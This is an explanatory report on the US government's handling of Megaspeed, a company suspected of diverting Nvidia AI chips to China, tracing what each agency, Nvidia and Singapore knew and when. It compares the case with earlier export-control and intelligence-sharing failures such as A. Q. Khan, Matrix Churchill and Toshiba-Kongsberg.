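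The public record fits this explanation better than it fits a shortage of information or staff. If Reuters' sources are right, the committee had already reviewed and approved more than 100 names. BIS could also publish changes to the list, since it removed the Chinese entity in November 2025, a month into the gap. On the day the removal took effect, BIS also suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year, only six weeks after publishing it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule had extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by certain listed parties. Without it, a listed company could again set up a subsidiary that the restrictions didn't automatically cover, while BIS was adding no names to the list.

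China controls much of the supply of rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need, and an administration might reasonably decide that listing a company is not worth the retaliation. But officials who already had the names would be making that decision based on their priorities, so more intelligence would probably not have changed it.

Luck thought the gap was probably letting American technology reach adversaries, but nobody has measured how much. The unpublished names reportedly included dozens of Chinese companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to universities, and others whose parts turned up in Russian drones recovered in Poland. One of Reuters' sources said listing obscure companies like the drone suppliers mattered more to American exporters than listing famous ones, because exporters may not know what the obscure companies do. But a listing does not always stop a purchase.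 Reuters reported that a Chinese university with deep military ties bought Nvidia's H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist.

### What BIS has listed since

A Commerce official told Reuters that the November rule covers companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all with some link to Megaspeed (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The rule does not cover DeepSeek or CXMT. The listing came ten days after Bessent's public complaint, which suggests that BIS can draft a rule quickly when its leaders want one, though the staff may have started earlier.

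The rule requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption that BIS will refuse the licence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected that BIS had left out "footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so he argued the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's ability to buy them. A BIS spokesman rejected this and said exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

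BIS seems to have the better argument about advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already applies US controls to them worldwide. The listing adds a presumption that license applications will be refused. The omission could still matter for less powerful chips made abroad, which that rule does not cover.

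## The Megaspeed case: what each part of the US government knew, and when

BIS had suspected Megaspeed for about two years before putting it on the Entity List in November 2026. In that time BIS agents, intelligence agencies, cabinet members, Nvidia and the Singapore police each learned things about the company that some of the others did not know. Much of the public account comes from unnamed officials, some of whom seem to be blaming one another. The firmer evidence comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, a statement by Singapore's home affairs ministry, and testimony to Congress in December 2026.

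Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. It buys servers containing Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out the computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. US rules generally allowed such rentals at the time but prohibited moving restricted chips into China. Investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went there.

Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen, ran the company until August 2025, according to Megaspeed. She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

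Published figures for Megaspeed's purchases range from about $2 billion, in NDTV's *A Chinese Spy, Nvidia's CEO And A Secret Memo*, to up to $13 billion, from CBS News. New York Times reporters Swan, Haberman and colleagues, in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, found trade records showing that a sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. These figures may cover different companies and periods, so they do not necessarily conflict. Huang could not tell House investigators how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how much it had earned from them.

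### Boxes in Malaysia

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia because the size of its purchases had raised suspicion. The Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes, and US officials worried that it might be moved after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already reached China, but had no conclusive evidence. Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا* gives these details in an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation. Equipment can stay boxed for innocent reasons, and Huang later told senators that computers often sit in data centres for weeks or months before anyone sets them up.

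According to Tayyar, US officials then passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia. But in March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that an anonymous tip had prompted a police investigation into server sales, and that the tip had not come from any government. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that he also said the United States had made no request about the matter. Both accounts could be true if American officials mentioned Megaspeed without asking Singapore to do anything.

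Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. In May 2025, BIS investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Both the government and Nvidia say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, although a House committee summary dates that decision to October.

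The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports that Huang told senators Nvidia had tried to inspect its chips at Megaspeed but came to suspect that the company was hiding some of the boxes. Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, then stopped the sales. A BIS agent would want to hear about such a suspicion, but it is unclear whether Nvidia told BIS at the time.

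Nvidia did not tell the public about the ban. In October 2026, about sixteen months after the date Nvidia gives for it, company spokesman John Rizzo told Swan and colleagues that Megaspeed was like any other regional customer. He said Nvidia had investigated the smuggling claims and debunked them.

### Two governments interview the same executive

On June 24, 2025, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, who had flown in for it. Singapore police questioned her the same day and took her passport. They were investigating whether someone had made false declarations when buying servers.

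The police knew that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and suspected that some had continued to China. They wanted shipping records from Super Micro to find out. On July 7 Singapore asked US officials to help get the company to cooperate, according to RedState's *Singapore's Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce's Paused Chip Probe* (2026). From September, Singapore repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI. The home affairs ministry said in November 2026 that it had still received only "limited information or assistance". CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help* quotes a source who called Washington "not forthcoming".

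Singapore could not hold her passport indefinitely without charging her. On February 26, 2026, it returned the passport and she left the country. The police said she had given inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed. Singapore warned her and barred her from returning. An important witness had left, and there was no evidence of where the servers went.

Super Micro disputes that it gave Singapore little help. It says it worked openly with authorities in Singapore, Taiwan and the United States, and that Megaspeed was never its customer. The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that the Justice Department declined to explain how it handled the requests and that the FBI did not reply. American prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder three weeks after Alice Huang left Singapore, so they may have been guarding evidence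 for that case, though neither agency has said so.

### The Justice Department takes over

According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the joint statement says the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June 2025 check, but doesn't give the month. Administration officials told Swan and colleagues that Commerce handed the case over in 2026. But CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* reports that by November 2026 the FBI had been investigating for more than a year. The FBI may have joined in 2025, before the Justice Department formally took charge. The date of the takeover determines whose investigators should have received the intelligence that arrived that autumn.

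Accounts of what happened before the handover also differ. In August 2025, after the BIS investigators declined to meet Nvidia, Teter contacted them and said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had led him to believe they could talk. The Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), which cites the New York Times. RedState's other article says that Kessler reportedly stopped the investigation after Nvidia intervened.

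Prosecutors often ask another agency to pause an investigation so that it does not disrupt a criminal case, which would be quite different from a political appointee stopping one at a company's request. A person familiar with the BIS investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened, and Commerce says its agents followed procedure. The joint statement does not mention the exchange.

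Trade records show that, despite Nvidia's ban, Megaspeed and its affiliates were still buying Nvidia products in 2026, often through intermediaries. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, has asked whether the ban covered the affiliates Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. Megaspeed had also bought Nvidia chips from the American arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker whose parent company was already on a US blacklist.

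Members of Congress publicly took up the case after newspapers reported it. On October 13, 2025, Senator Tom Cotton urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Was Briefed on Alleged Chinese Intelligence Operation Involving Nvidia CEO* (2026). By then, the Commerce Department had been investigating the company for about a year.

### The intelligence and the memo

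By the autumn of 2025, the CIA had intelligence that Jensen Huang was the target of Chinese espionage. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence put the intelligence in a "book" for a small circle of officials with top secret clearance, according to an Axios article republished as Ya Libnan's *Nvidia scandal* (2026). People briefed on the surveillance told Swan and colleagues that President Trump received a briefing around the same time and chose to do nothing with the information.

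The intelligence came from surveillance of Alice Huang, and the reports at first concealed the name of the American she was in contact with. Intelligence agencies routinely "mask" the names of Americans whose communications they pick up while monitoring foreigners. A senior official can request the name, subject to review. Because masking protects the American's privacy and originator control protects the agency's source, an official may need permission under both rules before using a name.

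CNN's account, republished by Kahawatungu as *Intel intercepts implicating Jensen Huang in affair sparked classified Rubio memo*, dates both the intercepts that revealed the affair and the unmasking to the spring of 2026. According to the New York Times account, officials learned Jensen Huang's name before Trump's first briefing, about six months earlier. The agencies may have learned of a close relationship in the autumn and of an affair in the spring, but that would not explain why the two accounts date the unmasking differently.

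Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and national security adviser, then oversaw a classified memo summarising the intelligence. Axios dates the memo to March 2026, and most other accounts date it to the spring. NDTV puts it in 2025 but also says it circulated ahead of Trump's May 2026 trip to China, so 2025 is probably a mistake.

The memo's recipients included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Vice President JD Vance, the US Trade Representative and the heads of the CIA and national intelligence, according to CBS News. CBS's list, which may be incomplete, does not name Kessler, the attorney general or anyone investigating Megaspeed. One of Axios's sources said Lutnick "ignored the memo". The Commerce Department called Axios's reports "inaccurate and false" but did not say whether Lutnick had read the memo.

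The memo may also have expressed more certainty than the intelligence behind it. People briefed on the memo told the New York Times that it cited intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang to collect information on Jensen Huang (Barnes, Mickle and colleagues, *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang*). A source told the Washington Post that Rubio had recast a CIA report "in his own more assertive terms", according to Freedom Bunker's *Who Whacked Jensen Huang?* (2026). CNN reported that CIA officials were "not yet convinced" that Alice Huang had knowingly passed information to Beijing.

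In November 2026 the agencies gave congressional staff a weaker assessment. They said Alice Huang had been in contact with a ministry officer since at least the spring of 2025, but they had no indication that the ministry had specifically tasked her with collecting information on Jensen Huang or that she had given it anything of significant value. Some officials think passing on any information would make her a spy, while others note that Chinese business leaders can be compelled to stay in touch with the security services, according to Business Today's *No evidence Alice Huang was directed by Chinese intelligence to spy*.

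Someone who read only the memo could not have weighed these doubts. If the Post's source is right, that would have made the warning harder to ignore and easier to dismiss later. Several people who read the memo told CNN it was prudent to circulate it anyway, because its readers were dealing with Jensen Huang on the government's behalf.

In May 2026, aboard Air Force One, Rubio reportedly reminded Trump of the intelligence before Huang joined the president's China delegation in Alaska. This was the second time in seven months that someone had told the president about it, according to the New York Times account in Mint's *'He did nothing about it'*. Trump denies that he knew about the relationship at the time of the trip.

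A day after the stop in Alaska, the short seller Culper Research published a 40-page report on Nvidia and Megaspeed, according to *The Jensen Huang file*, an opinion piece in the National Herald. Culper had a motive to make the case look bad, because short sellers profit when a company's share price falls. But anyone at Commerce could now read detailed allegations about Megaspeed without a security clearance.

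By late October 2026, just before the New York Times reported on the intelligence, the main facts seem to have been divided like this:

| Fact | Who had it | Who apparently lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia equipment was still boxed at the Malaysian site in 2024 | BIS and, by one account, Nvidia, Singapore and Malaysia; newspaper readers from October 2025 | Suppliers, until the press reported it |
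| Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections | Nvidia | The public, and possibly BIS |
| Where the servers went after Malaysia | Whoever moved them | Singapore police |
| Alice Huang had contacts with Chinese intelligence | US intelligence agencies, the president and a small group of senior officials | Jensen Huang and, as far as is known, the BIS agents |
| Several departments wanted to list Megaspeed | Those departments and Commerce's leaders | Suppliers and the public |

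### What came out in November and December 2026

On November 9, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said that intelligence officials had briefed the Gang of Eight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers briefed on Nvidia affair as security concerns mount* (2026). These are the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. It is unclear whether any of them knew earlier. The agencies briefed the committees' staff on November 24 but did not provide Rubio's memo, which both committees had requested, so Congress could not compare it with the original intelligence.

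On November 13, the day after Jensen Huang resigned, Bessent complained that "Commerce has the pen" and said his deputy had been "pushing this for months". According to Axios, as reported by Business Today, other departments repeatedly warned Kessler about Megaspeed at deputy-level meetings, and he answered that the decision was Lutnick's. Axios also reported that Trump had supported action against the company three times, but that Lutnick delayed it.

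The claim about Trump's support is hard to reconcile with the report that he chose to do nothing after his briefing. He might have backed restrictions on Megaspeed while refusing to act on the personal intelligence about Huang. Officials loyal to the president may also have wanted Lutnick to take the blame. Commerce denied the report that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about the company, and Bessent declined to comment on it.

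The joint statement followed on November 17. It said that proactive monitoring had led Commerce to Megaspeed in 2024 and that 17 people had been charged in six smuggling investigations under Trump, and it praised Lutnick and Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The statement did not identify any of the 17 as a defendant in the Megaspeed case or explain why Commerce had not listed the company. "The facts here just don't add up," McGuire said. Commerce listed Megaspeed six days later, on the day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang.

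House investigators interviewed Huang in private for 11 hours on December 1 and heard from Teter the next day. Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He had previously said there was no evidence of diversion, but he now said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also said that Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any of them.

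The hearings did not settle who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. Huang said Teter was in charge of it, but Teter told lawmakers that he was not. If both were sincere, even a clear warning from BIS might have reached someone who thought acting on it was another person's job. Nvidia says it has since formed an export control committee.

### Whether the government warned Nvidia

Nvidia told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it had blocked Megaspeed even though Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*. This does not rule out that the government warned Nvidia in another way, such as through a red-flag letter from BIS or an official raising the matter in a meeting.

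Huang's testimony makes the broader claim hard to believe. He knew of the investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to this one customer. Nvidia could tell from this that BIS suspected diversion, even without a formal notice. Tayyar also reports that Nvidia had been in contact with the US government about Megaspeed.

The government does seem to have kept the intelligence about Alice Huang from Nvidia. Counterintelligence officials sometimes give Americans a defensive briefing to tell them that a foreign intelligence service is targeting them. Jensen Huang testified that he never had one and that Trump never raised the allegations with him before they became public, according to IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Says US Never Briefed Him on Alleged Chinese Spy*. Senator Jack Reed said Jensen Huang should have been warned whether or not Alice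 Huang turned out to be an intelligence asset. Jensen Huang told him that he still did not believe she was one.

The lack of a CIA briefing had practical effects. While Jensen Huang was in China with Trump's delegation in May, Alice Huang asked him for a job at Nvidia, and he asked his team to speak to her. Teter said Alice Huang wanted to work on government relations in China. Nvidia did not hire her. Jensen Huang already knew that her former company was on the no-sell list, which gave him some reason for caution, but a briefing would have given him a much stronger one.

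After the December 1 interview, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration "did not tell Nvidia about its national security concerns". Hours later, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. He also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS had issued since January 1, 2025.

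If the list includes a letter to Nvidia about Megaspeed, Nvidia's statement was false, and any later sale without a licence could be a violation. If there is no such letter, the list would not contradict the statement, but Commerce would have to explain why it did not send one, since the letter would have been private and binding and would have revealed no intelligence to the public. The list could also show whether BIS wrote to the server makers, which matters because a letter to Nvidia alone would not have stopped a sale by Inspur's American arm.

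However, the list cannot fully show what Nvidia knew. It would not include red-flag letters or conversations, and it starts more than three months after the BIS official saw the boxes in Malaysia. The wider set of records that Scott told Commerce to preserve could fill those gaps, but ECRA's secrecy clause may still keep the answer from the public.

### What nobody has proved in court

Neither US department has announced charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang. Jensen Huang and Nvidia face no charges either. A person familiar with the matter told WKYU that Nvidia had received Justice Department subpoenas but was not a target of the investigations. Singapore did not charge Alice Huang, though it is still investigating Megaspeed.

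No court has found that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The purchase records show what its companies bought, and the rentals to Alibaba could explain why a small firm needed so much equipment. No court has tested the intelligence about Alice Huang either. Blanche said on November 12 that neither the Justice Department nor the FBI had confirmed that she was a spy.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate the allegations. Nvidia says it follows the export rules, and Jensen Huang denies sharing sensitive information with Alice Huang. She did not respond to the New York Times' requests for comment. A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington called the allegations "groundless smears and slanders".

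### Three explanations for the delay

Officials may have kept quiet to protect their source and the criminal case. Telling Jensen Huang about the intelligence could have alerted Alice Huang that someone was listening, and the surveillance was still going on in October 2026. The small circle of readers and the refusal to give Congress the memo both fit this explanation. It could also explain some of Washington's silence towards Singapore. Swan and colleagues could not establish whether the surveillance was why nobody briefed Jensen Huang.

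The need to keep any interception secret is a much weaker explanation for the delay in listing Megaspeed. Alice Huang had known since June 2025, when BIS agents interviewed her, that the US government was investigating her company. Blacklisting the company would not have revealed to her that anyone was intercepting her messages.

BIS also had evidence it could use openly. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that, according to company filings, Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that BIS later listed alongside Megaspeed, lent Megaspeed money in 2024 through Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as collateral. Together with the boxes and the unusual purchases, the loan might have met the Entity List's standard of significant risk, though a loan alone is not evidence of smuggling. The criminal investigation was still open when BIS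 listed Megaspeed, so an open case does not always prevent a listing.

A second explanation is that the people who could act received the warnings and did not act. Commerce had its own investigators' findings from 2024. If the Axios and CBS accounts are right, Kessler heard repeated warnings from other departments and Lutnick received the memo. For the listing, this is the best supported of the three explanations, because Bessent has said on the record that Commerce held it up. But he was defending his own department, and Commerce disputes much of the reporting. The memo is also weaker evidence than the headlines suggest, because it was about a possible intelligence operation and Lutnick might have learned little from it about whether chips had gone to China.

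This account also does not explain why Lutnick and Kessler would have ignored the warnings. They may have thought the evidence was too thin. BIS had no conclusive proof of diversion in 2024, and Nvidia was saying that its own investigation had found none. But the regulation requires a risk rather than proof, and the joint statement did not include this defence.

Policy towards China may have been the motive. Sources told Axios that Lutnick resisted the listing partly because he feared it would escalate trade tensions with Beijing. Swan and colleagues reported that Trump was wary of disrupting both Nvidia's sales and the trading relationship. In December 2025, soon after his reported first briefing, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Lutnick said Trump and Huang had discussed the idea more than a dozen times, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke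 To Trump*. In May 2026, two days after the stop in Alaska, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy those chips.

The wider gap in Entity List additions supports the same conclusion, since Commerce was reportedly holding back more than 100 other names. It is harder to say whether the policy was a considered judgment about trade or a favour to an influential company. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the investigation. The sources on both sides remain anonymous, including the person who told the Associated Press that there was no intervention.

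The second and third explanations fit together, and they account for the missing listing better than secrecy does. Secrecy better explains what Jensen Huang was not told. Commerce could test much of this by telling Congress when another department first proposed listing Megaspeed and when the chair of the End-User Review Committee circulated the proposal. If no department ever made a formal proposal, Bessent's complaint would be much weaker. If one did and the chair held it for months, Commerce would have to explain the delay.

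## Earlier cases in which identities or intelligence were withheld

Most of the government records that could explain the delay over Megaspeed are still secret. Much more is public about three cases from the 1970s and 1980s, thanks to a British judicial inquiry, declassified American memos and evidence from several trials. These cases involved Pakistan's purchases for its nuclear programme, British machine tools for Iraq, and Japanese and Norwegian equipment for a Soviet shipyard.

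### A. Q. Khan and the CIA's reported request

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam laboratory that did research for Urenco. The Dutch, British and German governments had set up Urenco to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Khan left the Netherlands suddenly in 1975, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE, and by 1976 he was working at a research laboratory in Pakistan.

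Some Dutch officials already suspected Khan. Ruud Lubbers, economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said he received information that year that Khan was stealing enrichment secrets. Frits Veerman, who had worked with Khan, warned the BVD, the Dutch security service. But the BVD already knew, according to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article on the website of the Dutch Socialist Party (SP).

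In a radio interview in August 2005, Lubbers explained why the Netherlands had not arrested Khan. According to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), he said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975 and again in 1986 to leave Khan alone because it wanted to learn more about his activities. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* quotes his version of the American reasoning: "Let him go, we will follow him". Rediff (2005) reported that Lubbers also said the BVD had asked his ministry not to act.

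Lubbers's account is a politician's recollection of events up to 30 years earlier, and neither government is known to have published a document that confirms it. According to the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, The New York Times had made a similar claim in December 2004 but dated the first request to the late 1970s, after Khan had left. Lubbers may have had that report in mind. The US State Department declined to comment on his account, Rediff reported.

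VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), a press release from the broadcaster, says that Khan took much more advanced centrifuge technology than the public knew. It says the Dutch government had hidden this from the lower house of parliament since 1979, and that the centrifuges later found in Iran and Libya were based on that technology.

Khan went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment work and sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. He claimed in a television interview that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 90 percent by early 1983, and that in December 1984 he told General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, the country's ruler, that a weapon could be ready to detonate within a week. The Federation of American Scientists, which published a translation of the interview, also quotes him boasting that his network always stayed "a step ahead" of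 export controls. Khan had reasons to exaggerate, but a US official told Zia in 1987 that American information also showed enrichment above 90 percent.

### The arrest of Arshad Pervez

By September 1985 the US government knew about one of the companies that bought equipment for Khan. The State Department suspected that the company's agents were trying to get aluminium tubes for centrifuges in West Germany, and it gave its embassy in Bonn information to pass to German officials. The officials replied in November that the tubes had not been delivered and that they had told German firms an export licence was required. The cables are in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *Arrest of Arshad Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

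The same company, Multinational Inc., later turned up in the United States. Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who worked on Pakistan, says someone at the Department of Energy told him about Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani living in Canada. Pervez had asked an American steel company for about 25 metric tons of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuges. Barlow had helped set up an interagency group on nuclear export violations, and he says the group's members worked with the Customs Service on an undercover operation, according to Public TV. Customs arrested Pervez in July 1987, after he tried to bribe an official for a licence. But Inam ul-Haq, the retired Pakistani brigadier who ran Multinational, slipped out of the country at the last minute.

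Customs had kept the State Department out of the investigation. Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia in August that his department had tried and failed to get information about it, but had still alerted Pakistan to "an issue here that needed to be addressed urgently". The declassified record does not show whether the alert mentioned an arrest. In a 2025 interview, reported in The Tribune's *Enemy within* (2025), Barlow said that senior State Department officials had secretly tipped off Pakistan about the plan to arrest the brigadier. If he is right, Customs had good reason to tell the department as little as possible.

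Congress also had incomplete information. Under the 1985 Solarz amendment, a country would lose US aid if it or its agents illegally sought American materials for a nuclear weapon. Representative Stephen Solarz, who wrote the law, asked for a secret CIA briefing. According to Newsweek Pakistan, Barlow told Solarz's subcommittee that the CIA had "scores" of "absolutely reliable" reports on Pakistan's efforts to get bomb technology. This contradicted what the members had heard from General David Einsel, a more senior CIA official. Dawn reports that Barlow says he was following the agency's orders when he briefed them.

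The administration was reluctant to cut aid because Pakistan was supplying the fighters opposing the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In talking points for Congress, the State Department warned against a "hasty reaction" that could weaken President Reagan in talks with Moscow. Kenneth Adelman, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to invoke the amendment at once. State Department lawyers argued that doing so before the trial could prejudice it. Solarz said the law required the president to act if the evidence made a violation more likely than not.

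On December 17, 1987, a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts. The same day, Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, which allowed military aid to resume. Twelve days later, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the purchasing network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding". In January 1988, Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and immediately waived its penalty on national security grounds. Pervez later won a retrial, pleaded no contest to one count, and left prison in April 1990.

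Barlow moved to the Pentagon, where he wrote a report on Pakistan's nuclear capabilities. According to Mother Jones' *Political Intelligence*, accepting the report would have stopped a $1.4 billion sale of F-16 jets. The article says officials dismissed the report as alarmist, and the Pentagon fired Barlow after he objected to an official's testimony playing down Pakistan's capabilities. The government also suspended his security clearances and invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit. Barlow told Mother Jones that "the intelligence was in the system," and FAS (2007) says later evidence corroborated his claims about both the smuggling and the attempts to conceal it.

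### Matrix Churchill

Matrix Churchill, a company in Coventry, sold machine tools to Iraq in the late 1980s. The tools could make civilian goods or munitions, so the licensing decision depended partly on how Iraq intended to use them. In 1991 prosecutors charged three of the company's executives with deceiving the government about the intended use in their licence applications, according to SourceWatch's *Scott Report*, which quotes the BBC.

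One of the three, managing director Paul Henderson, had been helping British intelligence. Styan (1996), in *¿Está armando Gran Bretaña a Irak?*, writes that Henderson had provided extensive information on Iraq's arms purchasing for many years. The executives argued in their defence that the government had known exactly what the company was doing.

Part of the government had known, but the information often did not reach the officials who decided on licences. Sir Richard Scott, the judge who later investigated the affair, found that the Defence Intelligence Staff had not made sure relevant reports reached the defence ministry's sales desk. According to The Independent's *'Muddled' communications that left officials in the dark* (1996), the responsible official at the Foreign Office and the one in the trade department's licensing unit were each unable to read intelligence reports for periods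 because a security clearance had not come through. Scott accepted that William Waldegrave, the Foreign Office minister who agreed to the licences, would have barred the sales if he had received the right reports.

Scott found a similar problem in the case of the "supergun", a giant cannon that Iraq was building with parts from British companies. Whitehall first heard of it in June 1988. The shortened intelligence report that ministers received gave no sign that British companies were involved, and so gave them no reason to examine those companies' exports.

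The Customs service investigated Matrix Churchill. Shortly before Customs first visited the company, the intelligence agencies told it that they had a source there. Customs learned that the source was Henderson only after it had arrested him.

Hiding Henderson's identity was justified because Iraq could have punished him or his contacts. To decide on a licence, officials needed to know what the machines were for but did not need his name. Clearance delays and misdirected reports kept the machines' purpose from them without protecting anyone.

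Before the trial, ministers signed public interest immunity certificates, which ask a judge to let the government withhold documents from the defence. The judge rejected the certificates, and the documents showed that Henderson had worked for British intelligence. Alan Clark, a former trade minister, then admitted under cross-examination that he had known the tools could be used to make munitions, according to the BBC. The prosecution collapsed, and the government announced an inquiry on November 10, 1992, according to The National Archives.

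The Scott Report, published in February 1996, did not accuse Customs of plotting to convict a man it knew to be innocent. Customs stressed this in HM Customs & Excise's *Disclosure of Documents to the Defence* (1996), which says Scott found no cover-up and no deliberate withholding of documents known to be relevant. Customs had an obvious interest in presenting the findings that way. Scott criticised Customs for inadequately briefing its own senior prosecuting lawyer, according to *Unsound advice and inadequate briefings*, a Guardian report by Dyer, Beavis and colleagues (1996). Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report* says he also found that ministers had failed in their duty to Parliament by not disclosing a change in export policy.

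### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

Around 1980 a Soviet trade agency asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find machines that could shape large ship propellers. A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and harder to track. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that the Soviet Union had learned from its American spy John Walker how well the US Navy could hear its submarines.

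Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to supply four milling machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could control nine axes of movement at once, but CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries, allowed only two. Both companies therefore told their governments they were exporting two-axis equipment for civilian use. Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines, and all eight were running in Leningrad by late 1984, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

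Japan's trade ministry, MITI, alone controlled export licences, and Wrubel notes that no interagency body oversaw its decisions. Its inspectors did not question the application. A Japanese police official told The Christian Science Monitor that when his agency used to ask MITI about suspicious sales, the ministry "always said the thing was not against Cocom".

In December 1985 Kumagai, Wako Koeki's former representative in Moscow, described the sale in a letter to CoCom. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian defence institute's study, reports that Wako Koeki had dismissed him and that he had allegedly first demanded money from Toshiba to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said they had instead pieced the case together from a series of clues, and both accounts may be partly true.

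Kumagai's statement also reached MITI, which questioned Toshiba Machine. The executives all told the same false story, and the first inquiry got nowhere, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. The American government then had to raise the matter repeatedly. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a declassified article by a CIA analyst who worked on it, gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened | Response |
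|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-1986 | The US government raises its first intelligence with Japan | Japan denies the allegations |
| December 1986 | A senior Pentagon official returns with fuller intelligence | Japan rejects it, using information from Toshiba |
| January 1987 | The US government presents evidence against both companies at a CoCom meeting | Norway begins a serious investigation, and Japan issues another denial |
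| April 1987 | The American press reports the sale, and interest in Congress grows | Japan opens an investigation |
| May to July 1987 | The House and Senate approve different versions of sanctions | Japan admits the violation and revises its procedures |

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, kept relying on the accused company to check the accusation, so better American intelligence made little difference. Japan reopened the matter only when publicity and the threat of sanctions made another denial risky. Norway's response was more useful. Its police started from the American information, collected 10,000 pages of company records, and found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987.

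Parts of the American government were also kept out of the discussion. The CIA analyst writes that senior State Department officials asked the agency to bypass the department's own Japan desk and intelligence bureau because they wanted to brief Japan quickly. Once the intelligence began to hurt their case, the same officials insisted that every assessment represent the whole intelligence community, knowing this would slow the assessments down.

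The change came after August 1987, when the CIA briefed officials on evidence that the parent company, Toshiba, had been involved in transferring microelectronics to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The analyst calls the evidence strong but not conclusive. Japan denied that the company had done anything wrong, and one official said that General Colin Powell left a briefing unconvinced. A Pentagon official argued that the CIA should brief only what it could prove in court. The article is a personal account by someone whose work was under attack, and it does not establish that the allegation was true.

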